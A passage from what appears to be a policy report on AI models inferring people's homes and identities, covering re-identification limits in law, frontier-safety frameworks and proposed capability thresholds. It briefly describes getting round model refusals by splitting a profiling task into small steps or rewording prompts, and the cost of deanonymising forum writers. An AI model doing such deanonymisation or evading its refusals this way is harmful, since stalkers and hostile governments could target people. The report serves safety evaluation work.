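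But the rule allows other details to stay in the record, and a rare one can undo the protection. If one person in 500 shares the nurse's occupation, as assumed earlier, and occupation is unrelated to age or sex, adding it leaves on average only about 0.25 other people who match her. The list of identifiers was a reasonable guide when matching records took skilled work, but it stays the same as models get better at using the remaining details.

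The rule has a partial remedy, since a hospital can't use this method if it actually knows that the remaining information could identify someone. But this could discourage hospitals from testing their own records with a capable model, because finding a patient's name would give them that knowledge, and they can go on sharing if they never run the test.

### Tolerated risks of re-identification

Medicines regulators limit the chance of identifying a patient directly. The European Medicines Agency (2016) publishes the clinical reports that drug companies submit, and the companies have to anonymise them first. For each participant, the risk is

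risk = 1 / (number of participants who share the same identifying details)

The European Medicines Agency recommends a limit of 0.09, so each participant should share those details with about ten others. It justifies this limit by citing a report from the US Institute of Medicine and precedents for releasing health data, rather than by estimating how much harm a 9 per cent risk would cause. A company may choose another limit if it gives reasons. The agency's *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024), which also cover publication by Health Canada, still encourage 9 per cent. The agency has since made the form mandatory, according to its *Summary of changes to the External guidance on the implementation* (2025).

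The United Nations figure of 5 per cent mentioned earlier comes from the Centre for Humanitarian Data, which runs a public data exchange. Aid agencies upload surveys of refugees and disaster victims, and the centre checks whether a combination of answers could identify someone, such as a 24-year-old widow in a particular camp. Its *Statistical Disclosure Control* (2019) gives 5 per cent as an acceptable risk, but a footnote adds that the centre had recently cut its default to 3 per cent. Farzanehfar and colleagues therefore used an outdated figure in 2021 when they compared it with their lower bound for phone data. Their bound of 22 per cent is more than seven times the newer 3 per cent default.

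The Centre for Humanitarian Data sets the exact limit with the organisation that collected the data, and it doesn't derive either percentage from a measured rate of harm. It expects to tolerate less risk in a conflict than after a natural disaster. *Improving the management of sensitive data on HDX* reports that aid organisations told the centre's researchers much the same.

Of the first 59 datasets the centre assessed, 38 were too risky to publish. It altered 14 of these with their owners' agreement and brought all 14 within the 5 per cent limit, but only five were published.

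The UN's 3 per cent limit and the medicines agency's 9 per cent limit can't be compared directly because they apply to different measures of risk. The UN figure applies to a dataset's "global risk", which is the average over its records, while the agency recommends using the highest risk to any participant. If a dataset covers 1,010 people, of whom 1,000 are in groups of 100 lookalikes and ten are unique, the average risk is about 2 per cent. The dataset meets the UN limit but not the agency's, because an attacker with the right facts could identify the ten unique people with certainty. Pouye and Sahlu explain that the UN team also checks individual scores for this reason. A dataset made up entirely of groups of 12 has a risk of 8.3 per cent, which meets the agency's limit but not the UN's.

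All these calculations depend on which details an attacker could know. The medicines agency counts a detail as identifying only if an attacker could learn it. It also expects companies to keep side effects in the published reports, because they matter to science. Suppose a trial participant complains on a patient forum, under a pseudonym, about an unusual rash in her third week on a new drug. A model that links the complaint to the trial could narrow the number of participants who match her from 12 to one, even though the published report hasn't changed.

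The UN centre's method addresses the risk of someone linking a record to a person and learning something new from it. The centre also says the method isn't designed to prevent "inferential disclosure", where the data lets someone guess a characteristic more accurately than before. Much of what models infer from people's posts is this kind of guess.

### The European test

European Union law has no equivalent number. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data but not anonymous data. Data is personal if someone could identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used". Recital 26, an explanatory passage, lists the cost and time required, the technology available when the data is processed, and technological developments as factors to consider.

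The EU's Court of Justice applied an earlier version of this test in *Breyer* (2016). A German politician objected to government websites that stored visitors' IP addresses. The websites could not connect an address to a name, but internet providers could. The Court held that the addresses were personal data for the websites if they had a legal way to get the provider's information, for example through the authorities after a cyberattack. They would not be personal data if identification was illegal, or took so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification was insignificant.

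In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court held that whether data is personal can depend on who holds it. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing EU banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It sent some to the accounting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the key. The Court held that coded data is not automatically personal data for a recipient who can't realistically identify anyone. The Board itself could identify the writers, so it still had to tell them who would receive their comments.

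Withholding the key protects a writer less if the comments contain clues. A shareholder who mentions his profession, his town and the year he bought his shares may give a model enough to find his name. The recipient then doesn't need the key to identify him, and data that was anonymous to the recipient becomes personal.

Cheaper inference can cause this change even if the data stays the same. Suppose a company holds 10,000 pseudonymous forum accounts, and a skilled investigator needs two days to name each one. At €400 a day, naming them all would cost €8 million, and the company could reasonably argue that nobody is likely to try. The search agent tested by Lermen and colleagues cost $1 to $4 per attempt, so trying every account would cost $10,000 to $40,000, which makes the company's argument much weaker. Low cost alone isn't enough, because the method must also work on these particular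 accounts and somebody must be reasonably likely to use it. But a company that classed its data as anonymous in 2022 can't assume that it still is.

*Breyer* also treats illegal means as unlikely to be used. That is reasonable when the data holder is a firm that generally obeys the law, but a stalker or a hostile government may ignore the prohibition.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing the relative approach into the GDPR as part of a wider package. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no means it is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, even if a later recipient had such means. This change would help organisations less as such means become available to anyone with a subscription.

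The member states rejected that change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position they agreed in October 2026 keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymised data. It would also expressly let developers rely on "legitimate interest" instead of consent when they use personal data to build and run AI systems. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Daten-Omnibus* that many developers already do so on disputed legal ground. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

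Companies that follow the European Medicines Agency's 9 per cent limit would still lack a clear line between anonymous and personal data. The limit is a recommendation about risk, and a court applying the GDPR would not have to accept it. In a response to the EU's data protection regulators, the European Medicines Agency (2025) asked them to clarify the conditions for anonymity.

### Sensitive facts that someone has inferred

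The GDPR places tighter restrictions on data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and on data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. The Court of Justice has interpreted these categories to include facts that are inferred rather than stated.

In 2022 the Court considered a Lithuanian law under which officials had to declare their interests and a public body put the declarations online. It held that publishing the name of an official's spouse or partner counted as processing sensitive data, because a reader could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. In 2023, in a case about Meta, it held that records of visits to certain websites and apps could also be sensitive, regardless of whether the inference drawn from them was correct or the company wanted to draw it. In 2024 it ruled that an online order for a pharmacy-only medicine is health data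 even if the medicine is only probably for the customer and might be for a relative.

These rulings set no minimum precision. In the earlier example of a forum search for members of a persecuted religion, only 8 per cent of the people listed were members. A company that compiled such a list in Europe could not avoid the restrictions by showing that the list was mostly wrong. In the first Kochava ruling, by contrast, the American judge gave the injury less weight because it depended on inference.

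The broad reading, which treats data as sensitive if someone could infer sensitive facts from it, becomes hard to apply as models improve. A capable model might infer something about a person's health or politics from almost any two years of their posts, or from a grocery list. Nearly everything people write would then be sensitive, and ordinary services could hardly operate. A narrower rule could apply only when someone actually draws the inference, but that would be hard to reconcile with the Meta ruling, in which the company's intentions made no difference.

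A leaked draft of the 2025 reform would have limited the extra protection to data that directly reveals a sensitive fact. The Commission dropped this limit from its published proposal, but it did propose an exception for sensitive data that remains in AI training material after a developer has tried to remove it.

### What carries over to models

Testers can use the distances already set in law as the resolution for their tests. Luo and colleagues used California's 564 m to score answers in their photograph test. But those laws rest on the assumption that a phone's reported location is usually right, whereas the best model in that test placed only about a fifth of the photographs within 564 m of their true locations. A capability threshold that uses this distance must also specify how often the model gets within it and how reliable the model's confident answers are.

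The definitions fit inference poorly. California's covers data derived from a device, which seems to exclude a home district inferred from a remark about hook turns. The federal definition covers the location of a person or a device, but the limit of 1,000 applies to devices. A list of 5,000 homes inferred from photographs might therefore fall outside the rule, although a hostile government could use it just as well.

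Counting people transfers better than measuring distance, because a count means the same thing in a city and in a rural area. A tester could convert each location error into the number of people living within that distance of the model's answer. An error of 200 m in Manhattan corresponds to about 3,400 people, while an error of 5 km at Wyoming's average density corresponds to about 180. By this measure, the Wyoming answer exposes its target more, even though its error is 25 times larger in distance.

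Applying a tolerated risk to a model also means accounting for the model's mistakes. The medicines agency's formula assumes that the details used to form each group are correct. If a model narrows someone to a group of 11 through four inferences that are all correct only 41 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example, the chance of picking the right person is 3.7 per cent instead of 9. The group could shrink to five people without the risk exceeding the agency's limit.

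The percentage itself is much harder to apply to AI inference. The agency accepts some risk to a few hundred or a few thousand trial participants in return for open evidence about medicines. A widely used model could process ten million accounts, and with a 3 per cent chance of identifying each person, it would identify about 300,000 people. The federal rule accounts for scale more directly by limiting the number of people or devices, with lower limits for more sensitive data. But those limits suit datasets, which have a fixed number of records, and the number of people a model affects depends on how many its users ask about.

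The European test comes closest to measuring a model's ability, because it depends on what means of identifying people exist and what they cost. But whoever holds the data has to apply it. If a developer released a model that could name pseudonymous writers for a few dollars, it could turn other organisations' anonymous datasets into personal data, and those organisations would have to notice and respond. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, applied the test to models themselves. Its advice, which covers memorisation but not inference, was that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant.

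The GDPR may not apply to the stranger while he searches for the nurse, because it exempts purely personal activities. It would probably apply if he published her name and address on an open website, but by then the people most likely to harm her could already have them.

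## Writing a threshold and deciding what it triggers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish frameworks with capability thresholds, and a European Union code of practice sets out similar risks for developers to assess. None of these four documents has a threshold for privacy or surveillance. A developer who wants one has to write it and decide what should happen when a model crosses it.

### What the frameworks cover

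OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: making biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on Californian and EU rules, which described the 2025 framework as still the foundation of the company's approach.

OpenAI's framework covers only "severe harm", which means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. There must also be a plausible route to the harm and a way to measure the capability that would cause it. The harm must be immediate or impossible to undo, and nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools available around 2021.

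Inference about people meets most of these conditions. Testers can measure it, a few dollars now buy a search that would have taken a skilled person days in 2021, and nobody can make a stalker forget an address. It falls short on severity, because a stalker usually hurts one person. State targeting comes closer to being severe enough, since a government could use a model to pick out thousands of people to imprison or kill, but Anthropic's cases rarely show what happened to the targets. OpenAI says its other safety work covers harms below this bar.

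Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns automated research. Anthropic limits the policy to catastrophic risks and deals with other harms through its usage rules and research.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explains that concentrating on a few risks should produce better safeguards than spreading the effort over many. Anthropic chooses those risks mainly by how likely and how large the damage is, and sometimes multiplies the two to get the expected damage. Millions of small risks can add up to large expected damage, but nobody has estimated the total for inference. Anthropic also gives more weight to threats that come with little warning, which would be a reason to include private stalking.

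Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misaligned models. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. So far it has defined them only for weapons and for models that might undermine human control, but it may add others. An inference threshold would fit there because privacy harms such as stalking can be significant without being as severe as a biological attack.

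The EU code names four risks that its signatories must always assess. According to CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, these are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so a developer could decide to assess mass surveillance.

*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group CDT, criticised the draft for putting privacy on an optional list, even though the AI Act mentions harm to privacy. CDT blamed a narrow reading of the Act, in which a systemic risk must result from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That reading suits inference badly, because the surveillance operations Anthropic found had all used its less capable models.

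A narrow scope makes sense for tests that need laboratories and teams of biologists, whereas tests of location and identity cost far less and have a known right answer. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had crossed its thresholds, but a tester who has a volunteer's address can measure how far the model's guess is from it.

Anthropic has already run such tests on photographs and tweets. It says that new classifiers (programs that screen requests) block the kinds of misuse it found, although the only classifiers it describes specifically are for weapons. It has not set a score on those tests that would oblige it to act.

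### The parts of a threshold

A threshold should be specific enough for two testers to reach the same verdict on the same model. It should state the harm first, because the harm settles most of the other choices. For example, a stalker needs to find one home, while a security service may want to identify thousands of people. It should then state who is at risk, because scores depend heavily on who those people are.

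The test should use the same evidence and tools that the attacker would have. The stranger has two years of the nurse's posts or 20 of her photographs, and he already knows she lives in Melbourne. He also has web search, so the test should allow it, even though the result then combines inference with lookup.

Resolution works better as a number of people than as a distance, as with the legal limits. With a limit of 1,000 people living closer to the model's answer than the target does, the answer has to be within about 180 m of the target's home in a city district with 10,000 residents per km², but only within 2.5 km in farmland with 50 residents per km².

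The developer can then choose the precision at which this attacker would act, and measure recall at that level. Cost depends on both, because an attacker pays for failures too. If one attempt costs *a*, checking one answer costs *v*, recall is *R* and precision is *P*, each correct answer costs on average

a / R + v / P

He makes 1/R attempts and checks 1/P answers for every one that is right.

What the model is compared with should also depend on the attacker. A stalker has no analyst, so the model should be compared with a lay person using a search engine. In the California test, the best model did about three times as well as lay people did. A government already employs experts, so the comparison should be how much cheaper the model is than they are.

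A threshold that compares a model with existing tools needs a fixed date for those tools. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. If each model only had to stay within five percentage points of the previous one, five releases that each added four points would add 20 points in total without crossing the threshold.

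Finally, the threshold needs a margin for skill that the test misses. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, using the highest settings and its best supporting software, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) likewise expects developers to use state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one conclusively rules out the risk.

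Developers can easily fall short of this. In notes on the first year of its policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It had also planned a safety buffer for a sixfold increase in scale, but it couldn't confidently predict with its methods how large that buffer should be.

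In one measurement on photographs, the GeoTrace system more than doubled the score that GPT-5-mini got when asked a plain question. A tester who asks only the plain question should therefore act when the score reaches half the intended limit.

### Finding homes from photographs

A threshold aimed at stalkers might read as follows.

> Each volunteer supplies 20 dated photographs from a social media account and the name of the city they live in. The model may search the web and use maps, at a cost of up to $10 per volunteer. An answer is correct if no more than 1,000 people live closer to the location given than the volunteer does. The model meets the threshold if it finds at least 20 per cent of the volunteers' homes and at least 20 per cent of its answers are correct.

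The required precision can be this low because a stalker who gets a wrong answer only wastes a journey. The budget is realistic, since running GeoTrace on 20 photographs would cost about $3.50.

The 20 per cent needs its own argument. Let *H* be the number of assaults a year that the developer will accept as a result of the model, *A* the number of people a year who try to find a stranger's home with it, *u* the share of them who could not have found it another way, and *h* the chance that someone who finds the home commits an assault. The highest acceptable recall is then

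R = H / (A × u × h)

With invented values of 10 assaults, 100,000 attempts, a half for *u* and one in 1,000 for *h*, the line is 20 per cent. With a million attempts, it would fall to 2 per cent. If only one successful searcher in 10,000 were violent, it would rise to 200 per cent, which no model could reach. A developer could estimate the number of attempts by sampling its own logs, but *h* would be much harder to estimate. Any line a company picks implies a figure for *H*, although no company will enjoy publishing one.

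Nobody has run this test. The closest results are Anthropic's scores on 6,000 Flickr photographs, which show how much the verdict depends on where the threshold is set. The last column accounts for the possibility that the tester elicited only half of each model's skill.

| Line for the share within 1 km | Over the line as tested | Over the line if better tools doubled every score |
|---|---|---|
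| 25% | None | Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5, Kimi K3 |
| 20% | Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5, Kimi K3 |
| 15% | Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5, Kimi K3 | All five |
| 10% | Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5, Kimi K3 | All five |
| 5% | All five | All five |

Sonnet 5 scored 9.9 per cent, just under the 10 per cent threshold. Lowering the threshold from 25 to 15 per cent raises the number of models above it from zero to four, including one whose weights anyone can download.

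These scores could overstate the danger to homes, because a kilometre is too coarse to locate a home in a city and models do worse on homes than on public places. They could also understate it, because the models had one photograph at a time, no search and no hint about the city. The best current models score close enough to 20 per cent that a developer couldn't rule out that they cross the threshold, which is a good reason to recruit the volunteers.

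The threshold also has to cover uncertain results. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that, after internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model. A statistical version of this "cannot rule out" standard would count a model as over the threshold if the upper end of its score's 95 per cent confidence interval reaches it. With 300 volunteers, a measured score of 16 per cent would trigger a 20 per cent threshold, while with 1,000 volunteers it would take nearly 18 per cent. This gives a developer who wants to avoid false alarms a reason to pay for a bigger test.

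### Naming pseudonymous writers

The second threshold uses volunteers who have posted under a pseudonym for two years and have never linked the account to their real name. The model gets their posts and web search. It meets the threshold if it correctly names at least 10 per cent of them at a precision of 90 per cent. The high precision fits an attacker who is working through a whole forum and can't check every name.

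Existing tests give opposite verdicts, depending mainly on whom the researchers chose.

| People tested | Named | Over a 10% line | Over a 3% line | Cost of attempts per correct name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users with linked LinkedIn pages | 67% | Yes | Yes | $1.50 to $6 |
| 33 scientists in real interviews | 27% | Yes | Yes | $4 to $15 |
| All 1,250 people in a set of real interviews | 3.4% | No | Barely | $29 to $116 |

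Only the Hacker News test measured the cost, which was $1 to $4 per attempt, and only that test showed 90 per cent precision. The other rows assume the same cost. The bottom group passes the 3 per cent line with 43 names out of 1,250, and would fall below it if six of those names were wrong.

A second condition could be based on the cost per correct name. Suppose a skilled investigator charges $800 for two days' work on one account, and the developer decides that $200 or less per correct name is too cheap. If each attempt costs $4 and checking a name costs $50, the formula gives $172 per correct name for the bottom group at 90 per cent precision, which crosses the threshold, and $283 at 30 per cent, which does not. The researchers could not measure precision properly for this group, so it is unclear whether it meets the cost condition.

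The two conditions catch different systems. One system might name 60 per cent of writers at $100 per attempt, and another 6 per cent at 10 cents per attempt, both with 90 per cent precision. A threshold based on the highest accuracy would flag the first and clear the second. But someone with $10,000 to spend on a forum could try only 100 accounts with the first system and would get 60 names. With the second, he could try 100,000 accounts and get 6,000. The second system is therefore worse for everyone on the forum except a writer whom someone has singled out, because the first is more likely to name that writer. A developer should set a maximum recall for targeted attacks and a minimum cost for mass searches, and treat the threshold as crossed if a system passes either limit.

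### One line or several levels

A single threshold is easy to explain, but it treats Sonnet 5 at 9.9 per cent very differently from a model at 10 per cent. Graded levels allow simple precautions to start early and reserve more burdensome ones for stronger evidence. For homes, the levels might look like this.

| Homes found | What the crossing triggers |
|---|---|
| 10% | A larger test with better tools, and work on safeguards |
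| 20% | Safeguards in place before release, and no release of weights |
| 40% | Exact locations of private homes only for vetted users |

Google DeepMind uses something like the first row. It sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main thresholds, so that it has time to prepare before a model reaches a main threshold between assessments.

More levels also mean more thresholds to defend and more opportunities to argue that a model belongs in a lower level. Levels that trigger nothing are useless, and OpenAI removed "low" and "medium" from its framework in 2025 because they played no practical part in its work. Fixing every precaution in advance can also be a mistake. Anthropic dropped its detailed lists of required controls after finding them too rigid. A reasonable compromise is to fix the threshold scores and the purpose of each response, but leave open how to engineer it.

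### What a crossing should trigger

Further tests are the mildest response and suit an inconclusive result. OpenAI calls its version "deep dives", which can include attacks on the model by human experts and evaluations by outside groups. Further tests delay a release but don't protect anyone by themselves, so the threshold should set a deadline for the developer to decide.

Refusal is the obvious response to a request such as "find where this woman lives", but it works less well when an attacker hides the purpose by splitting the work into small steps. In the profiling study by Chen and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro almost stopped refusing when the work was split this way. A model could instead give a coarser answer, such as the city, which still helps most people with an innocent reason to ask.

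Misuse detection looks for patterns across requests, so it works well against mass searches. A user who submits thousands of accounts and asks for each author's politics is easy to spot. A stalker who uploads three photographs of one balcony is hard to tell apart from a tourist sorting an old album. Refusals therefore matter more for the first threshold and detection more for the second.

Restricted access makes an ability available only to people the developer has checked. Withholding weights is the most drastic step because the developer can't take them back once they are released. It appears at 20 per cent in the table above, rather than at the top threshold, because people who download the weights may be able to remove the safeguards required at this level.

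A developer can run the test with these safeguards on or off, and the choice can change whether the model is found to cross the threshold. GPT-4o scored poorly on the California photographs largely because it seldom gave an address, but with a different prompt it correctly located some of the photographs it had declined. A test with safeguards on would have underestimated the model's ability.

The test that decides whether a model has crossed the threshold should run with safeguards off. A second test, with safeguards on and someone trying hard to get around them, shows whether the safeguards are good enough. If a model finds 30 per cent of homes in the first test and 4 per cent in the second, the safeguards are preventing most of the successful searches, and a new way around them would expose people immediately. OpenAI similarly writes separate reports on capabilities and safeguards. For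 a model whose weights it plans to release, it says the tests should include retraining the model, since attackers could do the same.

### Whether a line can take account of context

A fixed threshold does not account for why someone took a photograph or who is asking about it. Naming the street in a photograph of a protest may endanger the people pictured, while a hotel owner wants everyone to know where the hotel is. Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026) measured how well models tell such cases apart in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* "Contextual integrity" is the idea that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it.

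Their benchmark, VLM-GeoPrivacy, has 1,200 real photographs selected for features such as bystanders, children and political events. Annotators answered seven questions about each, including whether the photographer meant to show the location and whether a face was visible. The last question was how much a model should reveal: nothing, the city or country, or the exact place. Two annotators who labelled the same 200 images agreed well on this question.

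The researchers then asked 14 models where the photographs were taken. The best, OpenAI's o3, matched the annotators' level of detail 49.7 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for random choice. GPT-5 revealed too much for 47.6 per cent of the photographs in response to a simple question. Models also withheld harmless locations.

Some models did better when they chose a level from a list than when they answered freely. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the annotators 66.6 per cent of the time with a list but 47.5 per cent without one, and GPT-5 dropped from 64.7 to 45.3 per cent. The multiple-choice prompt included a summary of the annotators' guidelines, which the simple question lacked, so better instructions might close part of the gap. Several open-weight models did better when they answered freely, so better instructions probably won't help every model.

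The annotators had to guess what the people in the photographs would want, and their guidelines told them to withhold the location of any child or sensitive event. Private spaces made up only 2.5 per cent of the collection, or about 30 images, so the study provides little evidence about homes. It does show that the models tested could not reliably determine on their own when to withhold a location.

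This is a reason not to refuse every location request, but it isn't a reason against having a threshold. Once a model crosses the threshold, its developer must have precautions ready, and those precautions should block requests based on context. A benchmark like VLM-GeoPrivacy could serve as the second test, with limits on how often the model reveals too much and how often it reveals too little. Without a limit on revealing too little, a developer could pass by having the model refuse everything.

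People can also protect photographs before posting them. *GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses o3 to identify which details reveal a photograph's location, then edits the small detail that is most useful for locating it. The system makes three versions of the photograph, one with the detail removed, one with it replaced and one with a false detail added, and keeps the version that moves o3's location estimate farthest.

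On the California photographs, GeoCloak cut the share that GPT-5 placed on the right street from 13.5 to 3.1 per cent, and in the right city from 32 to 9.5 per cent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the street figure fell from 12 to 3 per cent. GeoCloak had not used either model while editing the photographs. An older method that alters pixels across the whole picture protected people about as well at city level but reduced image quality more.

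As in the earlier study of GeoShift, adding false clues could mislead the model even when hiding real ones did not. In one street scene in Columbus, Ohio, removing a famous shopfront left the model's answer unchanged, but adding a plaque changed it to Florida.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a platform could apply such edits before publication. The three edits take about 75 seconds on a data-centre processor, so a platform with a million uploads a day would need about 870 processors running continuously. Owners could also edit only the pictures that worry them. A developer shouldn't relax a threshold because this defence exists, since it does nothing for photographs already published and few people may use it. The defence also needs a model that can work out where a picture was taken and explain how it did so. A blanket refusal to do this would stop people from finding out what their own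 photographs reveal.

### Journalists and rescuers

Journalists work out where a video of an airstrike was filmed to check whether it is genuine, and rescuers may have to find a lost person from a photograph alone. Even an accurate detector of malicious requests would obstruct many of these users, because such requests are probably rare. If one location request in 1,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest, about eleven of every twelve flagged users are innocent. Closing their accounts automatically would be indefensible. Giving a less precise location or asking why the user wants it does less damage, though an attacker can lie.

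Rescue services and newsrooms could apply for full access in advance. Anthropic's 2024 plans for safeguards described vetting of this kind, based on a partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of the work. Such vetting favours established organisations. A freelance reporter in exile may have no institution to vouch for her and good reasons not to give her name, while a security ministry has official credentials and can describe its work plausibly. Developers can reduce the burden by restricting what users can investigate instead of who gets access. Most verification concerns streets, public buildings and battlefields, so a safeguard that covers only private homes and identifiable people would not affect much of it.

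Some legitimate work would still suffer, such as a search for a missing person last seen in someone's flat. The developer should count those losses when choosing the threshold. They are a reason to prefer the 20 per cent threshold to the 5 per cent one if the expected harm at 20 per cent is tolerable.

### Models that anyone can download

No developer's threshold can restrict a model that is already public, so a determined attacker whom Claude refuses can switch to one such as Kimi K3. Kimi K3 located nearly as many of the Flickr photographs to within 1 km as Opus 5 did. In Anthropic's test of linking accounts, which used invented protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata, Kimi K3 did about as well as the best models on the easy and medium cases. It fell behind only when the evidence was noisier and the invented people took more care to hide.

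The frameworks already allow for this. Google DeepMind may accept the release of a model when similar public models have few safeguards, on the grounds that its own model adds little risk. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if it says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than that competitor. This reasoning has some force for inference. If every stalker were equally able to run Kimi K3, safeguards on Opus 5 would prevent very little.

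But some stalkers are less able to do so than others. Running a large open-weight model takes some technical knowledge and either hardware or a hosting service, and a man acting on a grudge may just use the assistant on his phone. The strongest closed models also still have an advantage. Mythos Preview located seven more photographs in every hundred than Kimi K3, which would mean 7,000 more successes over 100,000 attempts.

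Each developer may also excuse its own model by pointing to the others. Anthropic's risk reports address this by assessing both how much risk its models add and how much risk there would be if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. Developers should report both figures for an inference threshold, using the fixed baseline for the second.

The threshold matters most for models whose weights have not yet been released. Kimi K3 would have crossed a 15 per cent threshold on the photograph test, and its developer could have run that test before releasing the weights. Now that the weights are public, the result can only help other people work out what to prepare for.

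## Forecasting when models will cross the threshold

Safeguards take months to build and check, so a developer who starts work when a model crosses a threshold will finish too late. Developers can use a forecast of the crossing date to decide when to start. The basic forecasting method is simple, but it gives only rough dates.

### Fitting a curve to past scores

The forecaster runs every major model, old and new, on one test, with the same photographs, prompt, tools, number of attempts and treatment of refusals. She plots each score against the model's release date and keeps only those that beat every earlier score, because an attacker can use the best model available.

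A share of photographs can't fall below 0 or rise above 100 per cent, so the curve she fits has to flatten at both ends. The usual choice is the logistic curve:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Here p is the share of photographs placed closely enough, t is the time in years, b is the slope, and a sets the starting level. The curve is easier to use in terms of odds, p / (1 − p), the ratio of photographs a model places closely enough to those it doesn't. On a logistic curve, the odds grow by the same factor, e^b, every year.

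In an invented example, the best model a year ago placed 10 per cent of photographs within 1 km, and today's best places 25 per cent. The odds have tripled, from 1:9 to 1:3. If they keep tripling every year, the best model will place 50 per cent of photographs within 1 km in one year (odds of 1:1) and 90 per cent in three years (9:1). If the slope is half as steep, the odds will take two years to triple, and the model will reach those levels in two years and six years.

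| Years from now | Logistic trend | Half the slope | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | 37% | 40% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 55% |
| 3 | 90% | 63% | 70% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 90% | 115% |

The straight line rises by 15 percentage points a year, as the scores did between the two tests. It reaches 50 per cent later than the logistic trend does, and after six years it gives an impossible score of above 100 per cent.

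A logistic curve can pass exactly through any two scores, so the fit is no evidence that the curve is right. Small tests also make the slope very uncertain. If each score came from a separate set of 100 photographs, sampling error in the slope alone would widen the forecast for reaching 50 per cent from one year to a range of seven months to about three and a half years. With 6,000 photographs in each set, the range would be 11 to 13 months.

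Some photographs, such as close-ups of a plain wall, may be impossible to locate. If they make up 40 per cent of the test, the curve should level off at 60 per cent instead of 100. In the example, the lower ceiling would delay a score of 40 per cent from about eight months to ten, and no model would ever reach 90 per cent. The choice of ceiling therefore matters much more for a threshold far above today's scores than for one just above them.

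### Why GeoBench gives no date for streets

The research group Epoch AI publishes results from an outside leaderboard that looks suitable for this method. Epoch AI's *GeoBench* describes a test on five maps from the GeoGuessr community, including urban scenes, rural scenes and user-uploaded photographs. Epoch AI keeps results for models that the leaderboard treats as outdated, which are needed for a long series.

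GeoBench reports country accuracy and a GeoGuessr-style score out of 5,000, and neither can support a forecast of when models will be able to identify the street in a photograph. Under the scoring guide in *AI Geolocation Benchmark*, a similar test, a guess about 150 km off earns 4,500 points. A model that missed by that distance every time would average 4,500 without ever finding the right street. Another model could get the same average by locating nine photographs in ten exactly and putting the tenth on the wrong continent.

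Country accuracy is even less informative. France covers about 550,000 km² and a circle with a radius of 1 km covers 3.14 km², so a model that correctly answers "France" must still narrow the area by a factor of about 175,000 to place someone within 1 km. Two models could both name the right country 90 per cent of the time while one places 5 per cent of photographs within 1 km and the other 30 per cent. Country scores are also approaching their maximum, so they could stop improving while street-level scores rise steeply.

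The samples are also small. Most models saw about 100 images from the main map, but some of the more expensive ones saw as few as 20. If a model's true country accuracy is 90 per cent, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points with 100 images and 13 with 20. The expensive models are often the strongest, so the scores that determine the trend may be the least reliable. Keeping only record scores makes this worse, because a lucky result on 20 images can remain the record for months.

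We can apply this method to two models tested on the same protocol. On the 500 street views that Grainge and colleagues used, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, placed 6 per cent within 100 km of the correct location, and GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, placed 11.6 per cent. The odds roughly doubled in 11 months. At that rate, a model would place half of such scenes within 100 km by around November 2027. If we treat the two scores as independent samples, sampling error alone gives a range from November 2026 to the middle of 2032. An estimate that is only accurate to within 100 km is still useless to a stalker.

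Anthropic's *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation*, the test on 6,000 Flickr photographs, is a better basis for a series. It already covers both Claude and open-weight models, but someone would still have to run models from 2024 and 2025 on the same photographs to see how fast scores have risen.

### Errors to expect

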